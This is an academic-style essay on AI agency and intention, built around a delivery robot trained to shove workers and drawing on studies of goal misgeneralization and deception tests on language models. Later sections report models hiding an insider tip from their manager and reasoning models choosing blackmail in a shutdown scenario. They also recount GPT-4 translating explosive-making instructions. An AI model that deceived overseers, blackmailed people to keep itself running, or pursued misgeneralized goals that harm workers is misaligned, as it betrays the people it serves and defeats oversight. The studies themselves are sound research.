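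We can stop the regress by specifying a change and looking for the smallest system that would adapt to it. If training is still running when the sensor jams, the network and the training program can adapt without help from the engineers. If training has ended, someone has to notice the problem and restart it, so the smallest system that adapts includes that person. Suppose instead customers stop paying for speed. The reward still subtracts 0.05 per step, so even a running training program would keep favouring the shove until someone edited the reward. We can leave evolution out of the system in all these cases because the engineers can respond without evolving.

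This rule gives the same answer as Kenton and colleagues for a robot still in training, but not for one whose training has ended. Leventov has a similar worry, pointing out that most readers think of agents as physical systems and that a system combined with the history of its creation is an odd physical object. An investigator can't question or switch off a training run that finished last year. But the rule identifies only what would adapt, and engineers can be to blame for a robot's policy even if a smaller system would have adapted without them.

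The need to choose variables leads some critics to doubt that there is a fact to discover. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measure reflects how well a formal model fits the system. Its main target is the later measure MEG. In one example, a mouse is in a maze with no cheese. Every path is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as an optimal search for cheese. In another, the mouse is replaced by a stone, which cannot move, so its behaviour is again both random and optimal.

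A test of adaptation handles these examples better. We can put cheese in the maze, move it around, and see whether the mouse's path changes. The stone will stay where it is whatever we do. The test is also objective in the limited sense that two investigators who agree on the variables, the change and the time allowed for learning should get the same result. They may still disagree about which variables to include, and an investigator who wants to blame or excuse a firm could choose variables that favor that conclusion.

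Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about several agents is harder to answer. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. A delivery robot would raise the same problem if the workers around it learned to avoid it.

Leventov questions whether the mechanism variables refer to anything real. He argues that a mechanism we can't intervene on, and can observe only through its effects, is a product of the modeller's imagination. This objection is serious for ants and governments but less so for trained networks, because researchers can change a simulated door and run the training again. Everitt answers that the experiments are valuable even if nobody carries them out, since describing one clarifies what a claim about agency means. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, which reprints the abstract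 of the journal version, also narrows the original claim, saying that the procedure discovers the presence of agents given a set of variables and under certain assumptions.

Two of the authors later helped to develop MEG, which can give a frozen network a high score. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the earlier method requires someone to label the mechanisms by hand and gives only a yes-or-no verdict, whereas MEG gives a degree. The two methods also test different things. Frozen network A gets the maximum MEG score in training because a goal predicts its choices there, but it fails the test of adaptation because it would make the same choices even if they stopped serving that goal.

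### People with settled habits

People can seem to fail the same test when they act out of habit. A woman whose firm has moved may drive to the old office on Monday morning, much as the mouse goes right on the first run after somebody moves the cheese. She will turn round if a colleague phones to remind her, and if nobody does, she will probably drive to the new office on Tuesday. Network A, by contrast, would keep shoving workers even after a thousand attempts had achieved nothing.

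Other habits are harder to change. Someone who moves to a country where people drive on the other side of the road may keep looking the wrong way for weeks, despite knowing better. The habit changes only with practice, much as a network changes through retraining. But the person's ability to learn is part of them. The robot would be more like this person if the developers left its training running while it worked.

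A person who could no longer form lasting memories would be more like a frozen language model. If someone told them that the sensor was broken, they could take the long route, but they would need to be told again the next day. Few people would deny that such a person is an agent, so it would be unreasonable to deny that a language model is one merely because it starts each conversation afresh.

This comparison doesn't strengthen the case for network A as the agent, and the training process is an imperfect substitute for an agent that could have decided on the shove. In the simple method, the program changes the parameters only after an episode has ended. The last shove in training and the first one after it can come from the same parameters, and the program doesn't respond to anything during either shove. If the door opened halfway through a shove, a person who saw it could stop, but the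 training program could only make the next shove less likely.

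## Testing which outcomes the system acts for

Suppose the robot stops shoving workers once the sensor jams and shoving no longer opens the door. It must have been shoving them for some result, but the test of adaptation doesn't show whether that was an open door, a quick journey or a delivered parcel. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, separate these possibilities by asking what an agent would do if it were sure to get one of the results anyway.

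### Guaranteeing the outcome

In its simplest form, their definition is that an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that other action at least as good for the agent. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow without water, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends the growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would stay at home if the insurers were certain to pay regardless, but not if the car were certain to burn regardless. He therefore intends the payment but not the damage to the car, even though he knows about the car. The definition covers direct but not oblique intention.

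The formal version compares the policy π that the agent follows with an alternative π̂ that it could have followed instead. Let U be the agent's utility and Y a set of outcomes. The condition is

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

The left side is the utility the agent expects from choosing π. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative, π̂, if the outcomes in Y still turned out as they would under π. If the right side is at least as large, the outcomes in Y are enough to explain why the agent chose π over π̂.

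The inequality alone would count too many outcomes as intended, because we could add the burnt car to the insurance payment and Bob would still stay at home. Ward and colleagues therefore require Y to be minimal, meaning that no smaller set satisfies the inequality. They allow sets of outcomes because people often act for several reasons at once. In another example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes, and none of these benefits would persuade her on its own. If we guarantee all three, she keeps her money, so she intends all three. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but guaranteeing this as well makes no difference to her choice, so she doesn't intend it.

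### The shove and the crate

Suppose for now that the delivery robot wants the highest return and has accurate beliefs about the door and the crate. It shoves the worker, drives on at full speed and gets a return of 0.50. We then guarantee one outcome at a time and look for the best alternative.

| What we guarantee | Best alternative | Its return | At least 0.50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Shove, then slow down for the crate | 0.40 | No |
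| The worker is off the sensor | Drive through without shoving | 0.60 | Yes |
| The door is open | Drive through without shoving | 0.60 | Yes |
| The crate falls | Shove, then slow down for the crate | 0.40 | No |

The robot intends to get the worker off the sensor, because it would not shove him if he were certain to leave anyway. It also intends the door to be open. It does not intend the crate to fall, because a guaranteed fall would give it no reason to act differently. If we guarantee both the worker's removal and the fall, the alternative again earns 0.60, but guaranteeing the removal alone gives the same result, so the minimality condition excludes the fall.

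Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision can affect the outcome and the outcome can affect its utility, which makes some of these calculations unnecessary. The crate fails the second condition because the reward contains no term for it. If the developers had subtracted 0.15 for a fallen crate, driving at full speed would have earned 0.35 and the robot would have slowed down to earn 0.40. Guaranteeing that the crate stays up would then raise the full-speed return to 0.50, so the robot would intend to keep the crate from falling.

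Which outcomes an agent counts as intending depends on how finely we divide them. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) shows this with a version of the trolley problem, using an earlier definition that Ward and colleagues build on. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. An agent can divert it onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has one variable for hitting the man and another for his death, the agent intends the hit but not the death, because the hit stops the trolley. If a single variable covers both, the agent intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable suits someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

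The robot likewise intends to move the worker but not to bruise him, if we treat these as two outcomes. Separate variables are better here because they predict that a robot that needs only an empty sensor would accept a gentler way of clearing it. But the fact that bruises didn't serve a person's purpose hardly excuses him for causing them by shoving someone off his feet.

### Choosing the alternatives

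The definition compares what the agent did with a list of alternatives, called the reference set, which the investigator has to choose. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is unemployment, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is another job that pays the same and would please his parents, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money in either job.

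Suppose the long route is the only alternative on the robot's list. Guaranteeing that the worker is off the sensor doesn't change what that route earns, which is still 0.20, so removing the worker no longer counts as intended. To avoid this result, the list has to include the route the robot took, but without the shove.

Comparing the shove with all the robot's other options also gives an odd result, which is that the robot intends to save time but doesn't intend the delivery, since it could have delivered by the long route. Guaranteeing delivery raises the return from waiting at the shut door from −1.00 to 0, and leaves the long route at 0.20 and slowing down at 0.40. These are all below the 0.50 from shoving, so delivery alone doesn't explain the shove. Guaranteeing a journey of 10 steps does, because the long route then earns 0.50 as well. If the only alternative is waiting at the shut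 door, we have to guarantee both the delivery and the 10 steps to match the return from shoving, so the robot intends both.

The minimality condition can also exclude something that the agent plainly wants. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student for whom good grades and a job are worth 10 each and studying subtracts 1. Studying gets her both, for a total of 19. If the grades are guaranteed, the job follows from them and she gets 20 without studying. If only the job is guaranteed, she gets 10 without studying, so studying is still better. The minimal set therefore contains the grades alone, and she does not count as intending to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. Ward and colleagues keep the minimality condition, so their definition needs a similar addition.

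These cases don't make the definition arbitrary, because the answer follows by arithmetic once we have fixed the variables, the alternatives and the utilities. But an investigator who reports that a robot did or didn't intend an injury should also report what the robot could have done instead.

### What the new definition repairs

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention in two steps. They first find the variables an agent intends to affect, much as Ward and colleagues do, and then pick out the value it intends to bring about, which must be the best value the agent considers possible. They admit that the second step fits uncertain outcomes badly, since someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the top prize but doesn't intend to. Ashton adds that an agent may be satisfied with a good outcome even if a better one was possible.

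Ward and colleagues show a worse problem with the older definition, using the example of a program that recommends videos and receives a reward when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the program a high reward that it did nothing to cause. Since this is the best possible outcome, the older definition implies that the program intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep. They drop the "best value" requirement and fix an outcome only where doing so is needed to satisfy the inequality. The program then intends the watching that its choice of video causes, but not the watching that would have happened anyway. They prove that whenever an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. If the worker would have left before the robot reached him whatever the robot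 did, the robot cannot have intentionally caused him to leave.

One of Ashton's criticisms of the older definition applies to both. The plane bomber's utility has to cover every combination of outcomes, including impossible ones such as an insurance payment for a plane that never exploded, and it isn't clear what utility those should have. The problem is easier to handle for the robot, because an investigator can simulate most of the combinations.

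### Reading intention from behaviour

So far we have assumed that the robot wants the highest return. Nobody has found such a want in network A or network B. The calculations therefore describe what an ideal agent with that goal would intend. For cases where we can't examine an agent's beliefs and utilities, Ward and colleagues give a second, behavioural definition. If Γ(M) is the policy that the system follows in environment M, the system behaviourally intends the outcomes in Y when

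Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y fixed as under the original policy)

and Y is again minimal. In other words, we guarantee the outcome and see whether the behaviour changes.

They prove that the two definitions coincide under two conditions. The system must be robustly optimal, meaning that it follows the best policy for its utility function under every intervention. It must also prefer a policy to the alternative only if that policy earns strictly more. When we guarantee Y, π still earns what it earned before, because we fix Y at the values that π produces. If the system then switches from π to π̂, π̂ must now earn at least as much as π, because an optimal system would not switch to a worse policy. This is the inequality. Conversely, if the inequality holds and π̂ earns more, an optimal system has to switch. If the two policies tie, the second condition makes it switch.

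Neither network is robustly optimal for the training reward, because A shoves needlessly at an open door and both shove uselessly when the sensor jams. We can still run the behavioural test on them.

| What we guarantee | Network A | Network B | Best possible return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker has left before the robot arrives | Drives through, 0.60 | Drives through, 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The door is open, with the worker still there | Shoves, 0.50 | Drives through, 0.60 | 0.60 |
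| The crate falls whatever the robot does | Shoves, 0.50 | Shoves, 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The worker will step aside as the robot reaches him | Shoves, 0.50 | Shoves, 0.50 | 0.60 |

In the first three rows, B leaves the worker alone if the door is already open, so it behaves as if removing him were a means to getting the door open. A keeps shoving even when the door is open, and stops when the worker has gone. If we took the test at face value, we would have to conclude that A wants the worker gone as an end in itself, which would make the harm a terminal goal.

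A reflex is weak evidence for such a serious accusation. A is not optimal for quick deliveries, so its failure to respond to the open door doesn't show that it is indifferent to the door. It may have no rule that uses what the camera shows there. The hypothesis that A is optimal for a different goal, keeping workers away from the door, fits the first three rows but not the fourth. There, A shoves a man who is about to leave, though a robot with that goal would gain nothing by doing so.

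The first row is also a poor version of the test. The definition fixes what happens after the robot acts, but removing the worker in advance changes what the camera shows before it acts. A then no longer receives the image that triggers the shove, so it would stop shoving whether or not it had an aim. The fourth row is closer to what the definition requires, and there B does no better than A. However, neither network had any information that the worker would step aside. If we retrained them under that guarantee for long enough, not shoving would earn 0.60 and the shoving would stop. The network together with its training therefore passes a test that the frozen network fails.

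Another option is to apply the test to the design. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) counts an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for a system's architecture. If quick deliveries had been certain anyway, the robot's developers would have had no reason to reward speed, so they intended quick deliveries. But the certainty that workers would be shoved anyway would not have given the developers a reason to choose a different reward, so on this version of the test nobody intended the shove.

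### The agents that ran past the coin

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural definition on trained agents in CoinRun, a video game where the player runs through a level, avoiding enemies, to collect a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end. It still avoided obstacles skilfully, so it was not simply failing to cope with new levels.

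The agent sometimes picks up the coin by accident, which makes its success rate hard to interpret. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that only cycled through moves to the right got it in 55.50%. The 3.63 percentage-point difference could come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive rather than from any tendency to seek the coin.

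Ward and colleagues point out that this agent keeps running to the end even when the coin is right in front of it, and conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. They contrast it with an agent that Shah, Varma and colleagues trained for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) on levels with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20%. That agent later collected coins anywhere in the level. It stops heading for the end when the coin is in front of it, so Ward and colleagues count it as intending to get the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in only 2% of training levels made a large difference.

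The negative result is more convincing than the positive one. Moving a coin changes how the agent can get it, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will get it. In the original training levels, reaching the coin also ended the episode, so an agent that collects the coin and goes no further may have had no chance to continue. A cleaner test would credit the agent with the coin at the start, let the level run, and see where the agent goes. Ward and colleagues also concede that they could not check every minimal set of outcomes, so they can say only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for running to the end.

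Langosco and colleagues tested whether the first agent was running towards the wall at the end of the level by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right, which suggests that the wall was not its aim either. Yet the part of the system that predicted rewards gave its highest values just before the wall. An investigator who had examined only those predictions would have misidentified the goal of the agent's movements.

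### GPT-4 and the translated instructions

Ward and colleagues also demonstrated their test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. They changed a prompt so that some outcome was already certain and compared the replies. A user who feared they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended the user to seek help.

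In another demonstration, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" once. It hinted at a long yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, and then stopped. When the user mentioned an apple instead, GPT-4 kept hinting, so it had not intended the user to say "apple". They then told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered the user towards "monkey" first and moved on once the user had said it, as we would expect if "monkey" was a means to "banana".

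The test gave a wrong result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but it refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Guaranteeing that the user already had this knowledge changed GPT-4's behaviour, so by the behavioural definition it had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

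Ward and colleagues offer two readings. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it. In that case, the investigators were wrong about how GPT-4 represented the situation, and it did not intend to teach anyone to make explosives. Ward and colleagues compare this to a philosopher's example in which a man on his way to murder his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have understood the text all along, and the explicit mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, they think, GPT-4 may have taught bomb-making intentionally.

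The test's verdict is unsupported on the second reading too. If the name of the explosive changed GPT-4's priorities, the refusal is not evidence of whether it had been aiming at the user's knowledge. Investigators could check this with a sentence that names C-4 without claiming any knowledge of it. If GPT-4 also refused this sentence, the name caused the refusal, not the guarantee. To choose between the two readings, they could ask the model what the French text describes before asking for a translation.

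The theorem covers only systems that are optimal under every intervention, and GPT-4 was also further from this condition than the demonstrations may suggest. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 adapts well enough to many tasks for the theorem to apply approximately, but they acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models meet the optimality requirement.

### Tests on newer language models

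Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran a closely related test on two more recent models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model played a trading program called Alpha, which had traded on a secret tip about a merger, and then had to say whether it had received non-public information. In one condition, Alpha's manager Amy did not know what the trade was based on. In the other, she already knew about the tip, so a false answer could not hide the tip from her.

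With no money at stake, Amy's ignorance raised the preference for concealing the tip by an average of 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. Whether the answer could mislead her therefore affected the models' preferences. But the size of the effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen when the question was positively framed, and only 8 and 1 when it was negatively framed.

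Ward and colleagues propose a slightly different test. Shkolnikov made it impossible to mislead Amy, while they would guarantee that she stays ignorant whatever the model answers. The difference matters because a model might avoid lying to someone who knows the truth so as not to be caught. If Amy were certain never to find out about the tip, a model that concealed it only to keep her ignorant would no longer need to conceal it.

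Shkolnikov also told the models that Alpha's objective was to maximise returns. If they were pursuing that objective, this information should have made them conceal less when concealment would lose money. With positive framing, it instead raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment kept the gains and by 3 points when concealment lost them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. The models may not have registered the payoffs properly, since checks on this fell below standard, and Shkolnikov treats the comparison as exploratory. As it stands, the result counts against treating either model as robustly optimal for the goal in its prompt.

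Another of these experiments shows why a single reply is weak evidence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Shkolnikov asked the models simple questions about a record they had been given. When the sampling method allowed the false answer, about one reply in five was false, including some where the model had given the true answer a higher probability. So if a reply changes after an investigator guarantees an outcome, the change may be due to chance. Comparing the probabilities before and after the guarantee avoids this problem.

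Added text can also change a model's behaviour without changing what it has reason to do. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted a model's written reasoning about its next move on a grid and inserted a sentence asserting that its second choice was the correct move. The sentence gave no reasons and guaranteed nothing, yet the model switched to that move whenever its confidence in its first choice was below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where its confidence was at least 95%. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the similar concern that context easily alters models' beliefs and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a language model steered the robot, we could tell it that the worker will step aside by himself, but we should compare the result with that of a similar sentence that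 mentions the worker without saying what he will do.

Some research measures intention without guaranteeing any outcome. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu and colleagues (2025) calculate a "deceptive intention score" from lopsided errors in puzzles about who can contact whom. In most models, the size of this score and a measure of how often the model contradicted itself tended to rise and fall together as the puzzles got larger. Shkolnikov objects that lopsided errors may reflect limits on ability, and that nobody showed what the models would gain by misleading the user. The objection is sound, because a broken calculator can also err more often in one direction without intending to.

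*Thought Branches* (2025) repeatedly regenerated parts of four reasoning models' written reasoning to test whether a stated motive affected what the models did in a scenario where they could resort to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds and had almost no effect on whether the models chose blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. This is evidence against taking the stated motive at face value, but removing a sentence about survival does not assure the models that they will survive. A more direct test would make the models certain that nobody will shut them down whatever they do, and check whether they still choose blackmail.

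## Whether selection by training amounts to intention

If somebody jams the sensor and retrains the robot's network for long enough, the shoving stops. Training therefore responds to what a shove achieves, even if the frozen network does not. One might then ascribe the purpose of the shove to gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step in whatever direction improves the score. Some philosophers similarly ascribe purposes in nature to natural selection.

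### Reasons that nobody had in mind

A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. It has a good reason, since the other chicks would compete with it for food, but it surely doesn't know the reason. Dennett, who uses this example, calls such reasons free-floating. *Nature's Mind* (2005), a blog post, describes a similar case. Ants carry dead nestmates away, which keeps the nest clean, but they are only reacting to a chemical and have no concept of death or hygiene. The post asks who recognised that removing the corpses would help, and gives Dennett's answer that Mother Nature did, by which he means nobody.

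Dennett means this seriously. He thinks natural selection can favour a design for one reason rather than another, although nothing in the process represents the reason. For example, cuckoos that cleared the nest got more food and left more offspring. A biologist who described only the births and deaths would miss this pattern, and so could not predict what would have happened under other conditions. Dennett even thinks human purposes derive from natural selection, much as a robot's purposes derive from its designers.

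Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, agrees that a purely physical description misses real patterns in natural selection, but argues that we don't need the full intentional stance to see them. That stance ascribes beliefs as well as desires, and ascribing beliefs to Mother Nature adds nothing, because she simply does what she "desires" to do. Likewise, we can predict where the robot's training will lead from the returns of the options the network tries, and we would predict nothing more by supposing that the training program has beliefs about doors.

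### Sober's sorting toy

The philosopher Elliott Sober describes what selection does without ascribing mental states to it. He explains his distinction with his son's toy, in a 1984 passage quoted in *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017). The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls of different sizes and a stack of discs with holes that get smaller from top to bottom. When the child shakes it, each ball falls until it reaches a disc whose holes are too small for it. Balls of the same size have the same colour, and the smallest happen to be black, so the black balls end up at the bottom.

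The toy selects the black balls, but it selects them for being small. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) says there is *selection of* a trait if individuals with the trait are fitter on average than those without it, and *selection for* a trait if having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. Natural selection increased both the heart's pumping of blood and its thumping noises, but there was selection only for the pumping. Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk give the whiteness of bones as another example on LessWrong. Evolution favoured bones with a useful structure, and these happened to be white.

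The trait that comes along may even be harmful. *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober, 2010) mentions genes that have two effects and genes that sit close together on a chromosome. If one effect or gene is useful enough, a harmful one can spread with it. The paper also defines a trait as an adaptation for doing X if the trait evolved because there was selection for it, and there was selection for it because it caused X.

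### What training selected in the robot

We can apply these definitions to the robot by replacing survival and reproduction with the return. The shove earns 0.30 more than the long route. To find out which of the shove's effects is responsible, we can switch them on and off in a simulation, just as biologists studying two genes that always occur together can disable one, then the other, then both, and see how the organisms fare.

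| Behaviour | Effect we switch on or off | Return with the effect | Return without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoves, then drives at full speed | The door opens | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Tries the short route without shoving | The door opens | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| Shoves, then drives at full speed | The crate falls | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shoves, then slows down | The crate falls | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Shoving is worthless if the door stays shut, and it wastes 0.10 if the door opens anyway. Training therefore selected the shove for opening the door, despite the two steps it takes. Whether the crate falls makes no difference at either speed. Training selected full speed because it saves 0.10, and the crate's fall came with it, like the colour of the balls.

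Selection therefore distinguishes the shove from the crate in the same way that we distinguished a person's means from her side effect, though selection involves no mind. The two distinctions match because the earlier test of guaranteed outcomes compares the same returns.

A single update does not separate behavior that contributed to success from behavior that merely accompanied it. Suppose the robot also beeps at the door in half of its episodes, at random, and the beep changes nothing. After a successful episode with a beep, the program makes both beeping and shoving more probable. Over many episodes, good returns are no more frequent with a beep than without one, so the changes to beeping cancel out on average. If training is short, they may not cancel out, and the robot may end up with a useless habit of beeping.

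### Fodor's objection

In *Against Darwinism*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor denies that natural selection can separate traits that always occur together. His example is frogs that snap at flies. Where nearly all the small black dots in the air are flies, a frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at black dots catch the same food, so selection favours both equally. If we say that frogs evolved to snap at flies in particular, we are also claiming something about other circumstances, for instance that selection would not have favoured them if most of the dots had been pellets.

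Fodor thinks only a mind or a law about which traits selection favours could make such a claim true. In his example, Granny breeds zinnias to sell, and the ones with the most elaborate roots happen to sell best. She selects them for their price and not for their roots, because the price is what she has in mind. Natural selection has no mind, and Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini later argued that there are no such laws either, because whether a trait helps depends too much on the circumstances.

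Sober replies that selection for a trait depends only on what causes success. He adds that Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that science can separate causes from things that merely accompany them. If whisky with ice makes someone tipsy, we can test the whisky and the ice separately. We could also muffle a heart without stopping it from pumping. The experimenters have minds, but they discover a causal fact about a process that has none. Stevan Harnad makes a similar point in *On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution*. A breeder can select for only one of two linked traits, and reproductive success can also depend on only one of them.

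Dependence on circumstances does not rule out laws either. The gravitational force on the earth depends on the sun, the moon and everything else, but there are still laws of gravity. Sober's biological example is R. A. Fisher's model of sex ratios. If a population has more males than females, mates at random, and uses as many resources to raise a son as a daughter, there will be selection for producing daughters.

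Fodor's argument is even weaker against training. He accepts that there is a fact about what a sorting toy selects for, because the toy's structure determines what can get through. A training program is also a mechanism, and its developers can read it. They can calculate the reward the robot would have received with a jammed sensor or a crate fixed to the wall, so they can work out what training selects for without assuming a mind in the program or a general law of selection.

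His argument does have some force when applied to the contents of an animal's mind or a network. Flies fed the frogs and pellets would not have, but this doesn't show whether a frog takes itself to be snapping at a fly or at a black dot. Similarly, the returns show that shoving was rewarded because it opened the door, but not whether the network learned A's rule or B's. So a network is not necessarily aiming at the effect its behaviour was selected for.

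### Functions that come from history

The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that a trait's history fixes its function. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 proposal that rejects this approach for AI, illustrates the approach with frogs. Suppose some brain activity helped ancestral frogs reproduce by carrying information about flies. The same activity in frogs today then has the function of carrying that information, and it represents flies. If a pellet triggers the activity, the frog has made a mistake.

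Millikan and Dennett both explain minds by natural selection, but they disagree about how definite functions are. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan traces the disagreement to Dennett's view that the intentional stance is more basic than the design stance. If we can identify a design only by interpreting it as the work of a rational designer, we always have some freedom in saying what it is for.

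Dennett's example is a vending machine built to accept American quarters. It also accepts Panamanian quarter-balboas, because American mints made them from the same stock. In the United States, accepting a quarter-balboa is an error. If a drinks company in Panama chooses the machine because it detects quarter-balboas, accepting a quarter becomes the error there, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett holds that when the evidence supports two accounts of a thing's function equally well, no deeper fact settles which is right.

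If a behavior's function is fixed by its history, network A's shoves at an open door are misfires, because the shove became common by opening the door. These shoves can look as if A wants the worker gone as an end in itself. Their history is a reason not to describe the harm that way, but it doesn't show that A wanted the door open.

Language models are harder cases. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) argues that these theories earned their credibility from animals without language, which evolved to do things like feed and flee, and that they lose their explanatory force for systems selected for adequate language. The objection matters less for the robot, because its returns depended on whether a door opened. A model that has only learned to predict text can write about opening doors, but its success has never depended on a door opening.

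### Dretske on learning

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that evolution was not enough to make a behaviour an action and that the individual had to learn the behaviour. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's three conditions. An internal state of the system must correlate with some feature of its surroundings. The system must learn to behave in a certain way when it is in that state. It must learn this partly because of the correlation.

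Butlin's example is a bird that pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. It learns to peck whenever its visual system enters the state that goes with red pellets. Dretske would say that the bird now thinks there is a red pellet in front of it, and that this thought governs the pecking. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must have some internal state that tracks the season, but it has learned nothing, so the change is not an action.

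Dennett objects that if learning can give an internal state a function during one animal's life, natural selection can do the same over the life of a species. Fodor objects that an animal's learning has no definite end after which its mistakes count as errors. This problem doesn't arise for the robot, because its engineers freeze the parameters at a definite moment.

Network A meets all three conditions. One of its states registers a worker at the door, training linked this state to shoving, and the link led to success because the worker was standing on the sensor. But Butlin thinks the conditions are too easy to meet, since AlexNet, an image classifier trained on correctly labelled pictures, also meets them. AlexNet's labels have no effect on which picture it receives next, so it cannot learn to do one thing for the sake of another. Butlin therefore adds that a system must produce outputs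 because they contribute to success over a whole episode. He argues that systems trained on rewards can do this, unlike systems trained on correct answers.

He illustrates the point with Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward Q(s, a) to expect from taking action a in state s. After each action, the program moves its estimate in the direction of this error:

r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

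Here r is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next state, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. For the robot, let γ be 1. Treat the shove as one action with a reward of −0.10 and the drive through the open door as one action with a reward of 0.60. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and each changes by the full error.

The first shove gives an error of −0.10, so shoving looks like a bad idea. The drive that follows raises the estimate for driving through an open door to 0.60. The next time the robot shoves, the error is −0.10 + 0.60 − (−0.10) = 0.60, and the estimate for shoving rises to 0.50 because the shove now gets credit for making the drive possible.

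Butlin concludes that such a system has goals and is an agent, though only in a minimal sense that requires no plans or reflection. Agency in this sense falls short of intention. Under Dretske's conditions, network A has a thought about the present, that a worker is on the sensor. The door's opening explains how the shove became established, but A doesn't have to expect the door to open.

### Whether gradient descent is more like learning or evolution

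Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's *What Darwin Got Wrong* treats natural selection and the psychologist B. F. Skinner's account of learning as two versions of the same idea. Skinner thought that animals learn because rewards strengthen the behaviour that leads to them. Whether or not he was right about animals, this describes the robot's training fairly well. But learning and evolution differ in ways that affect whose reason explains the shove.

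| Feature | Natural selection | Learning by an animal | Gradient descent on rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | A population | An individual | One network's parameters |
| What gets the credit | Whole organisms | Particular acts | A whole episode or single actions, depending on the method |
| What remains of the past | Inherited genes | Habits and sometimes memories | Changed parameters |
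| Foresight | None | Some, in some animals | None in the simplest method |

Levins and Lewontin's *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* explains that in theories of historical change before Darwin, each thing changed during its own life. In Darwin's theory, a population changes because some members leave more offspring than others. Gradient descent is closer to the older picture, because the same network shoves in a third of its first episodes and in almost all of its later ones. The sorting toy is misleading here, because shaking it rearranges the balls without changing any of them.

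This difference affects what selection can explain. *What selection can and cannot explain* (Helgeson 2013) recounts Sober's argument that natural selection cannot explain why an individual has its traits rather than different ones. On Sober's view, selection may explain why most cuckoos clear their nests, but not why this cuckoo does. Training, by contrast, does explain why this network shoves. Dretske's view suits the network well on this point, since the shove comes from the network's own history. It suits copies less well, because if a firm loads the finished parameters into a thousand new robots, each inherits the shove without having learned anything, as a cuckoo inherits its behaviour.

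Training assigns credit in ways that resemble both natural selection and animal learning. The policy-gradient method credits or blames a whole episode at once, much as natural selection favours or eliminates a whole organism. But it also calculates which way to move each parameter, whereas mutations aren't biased towards useful changes. Q-learning credits one action at a time, which is more like an animal learning that a particular act brings a reward.

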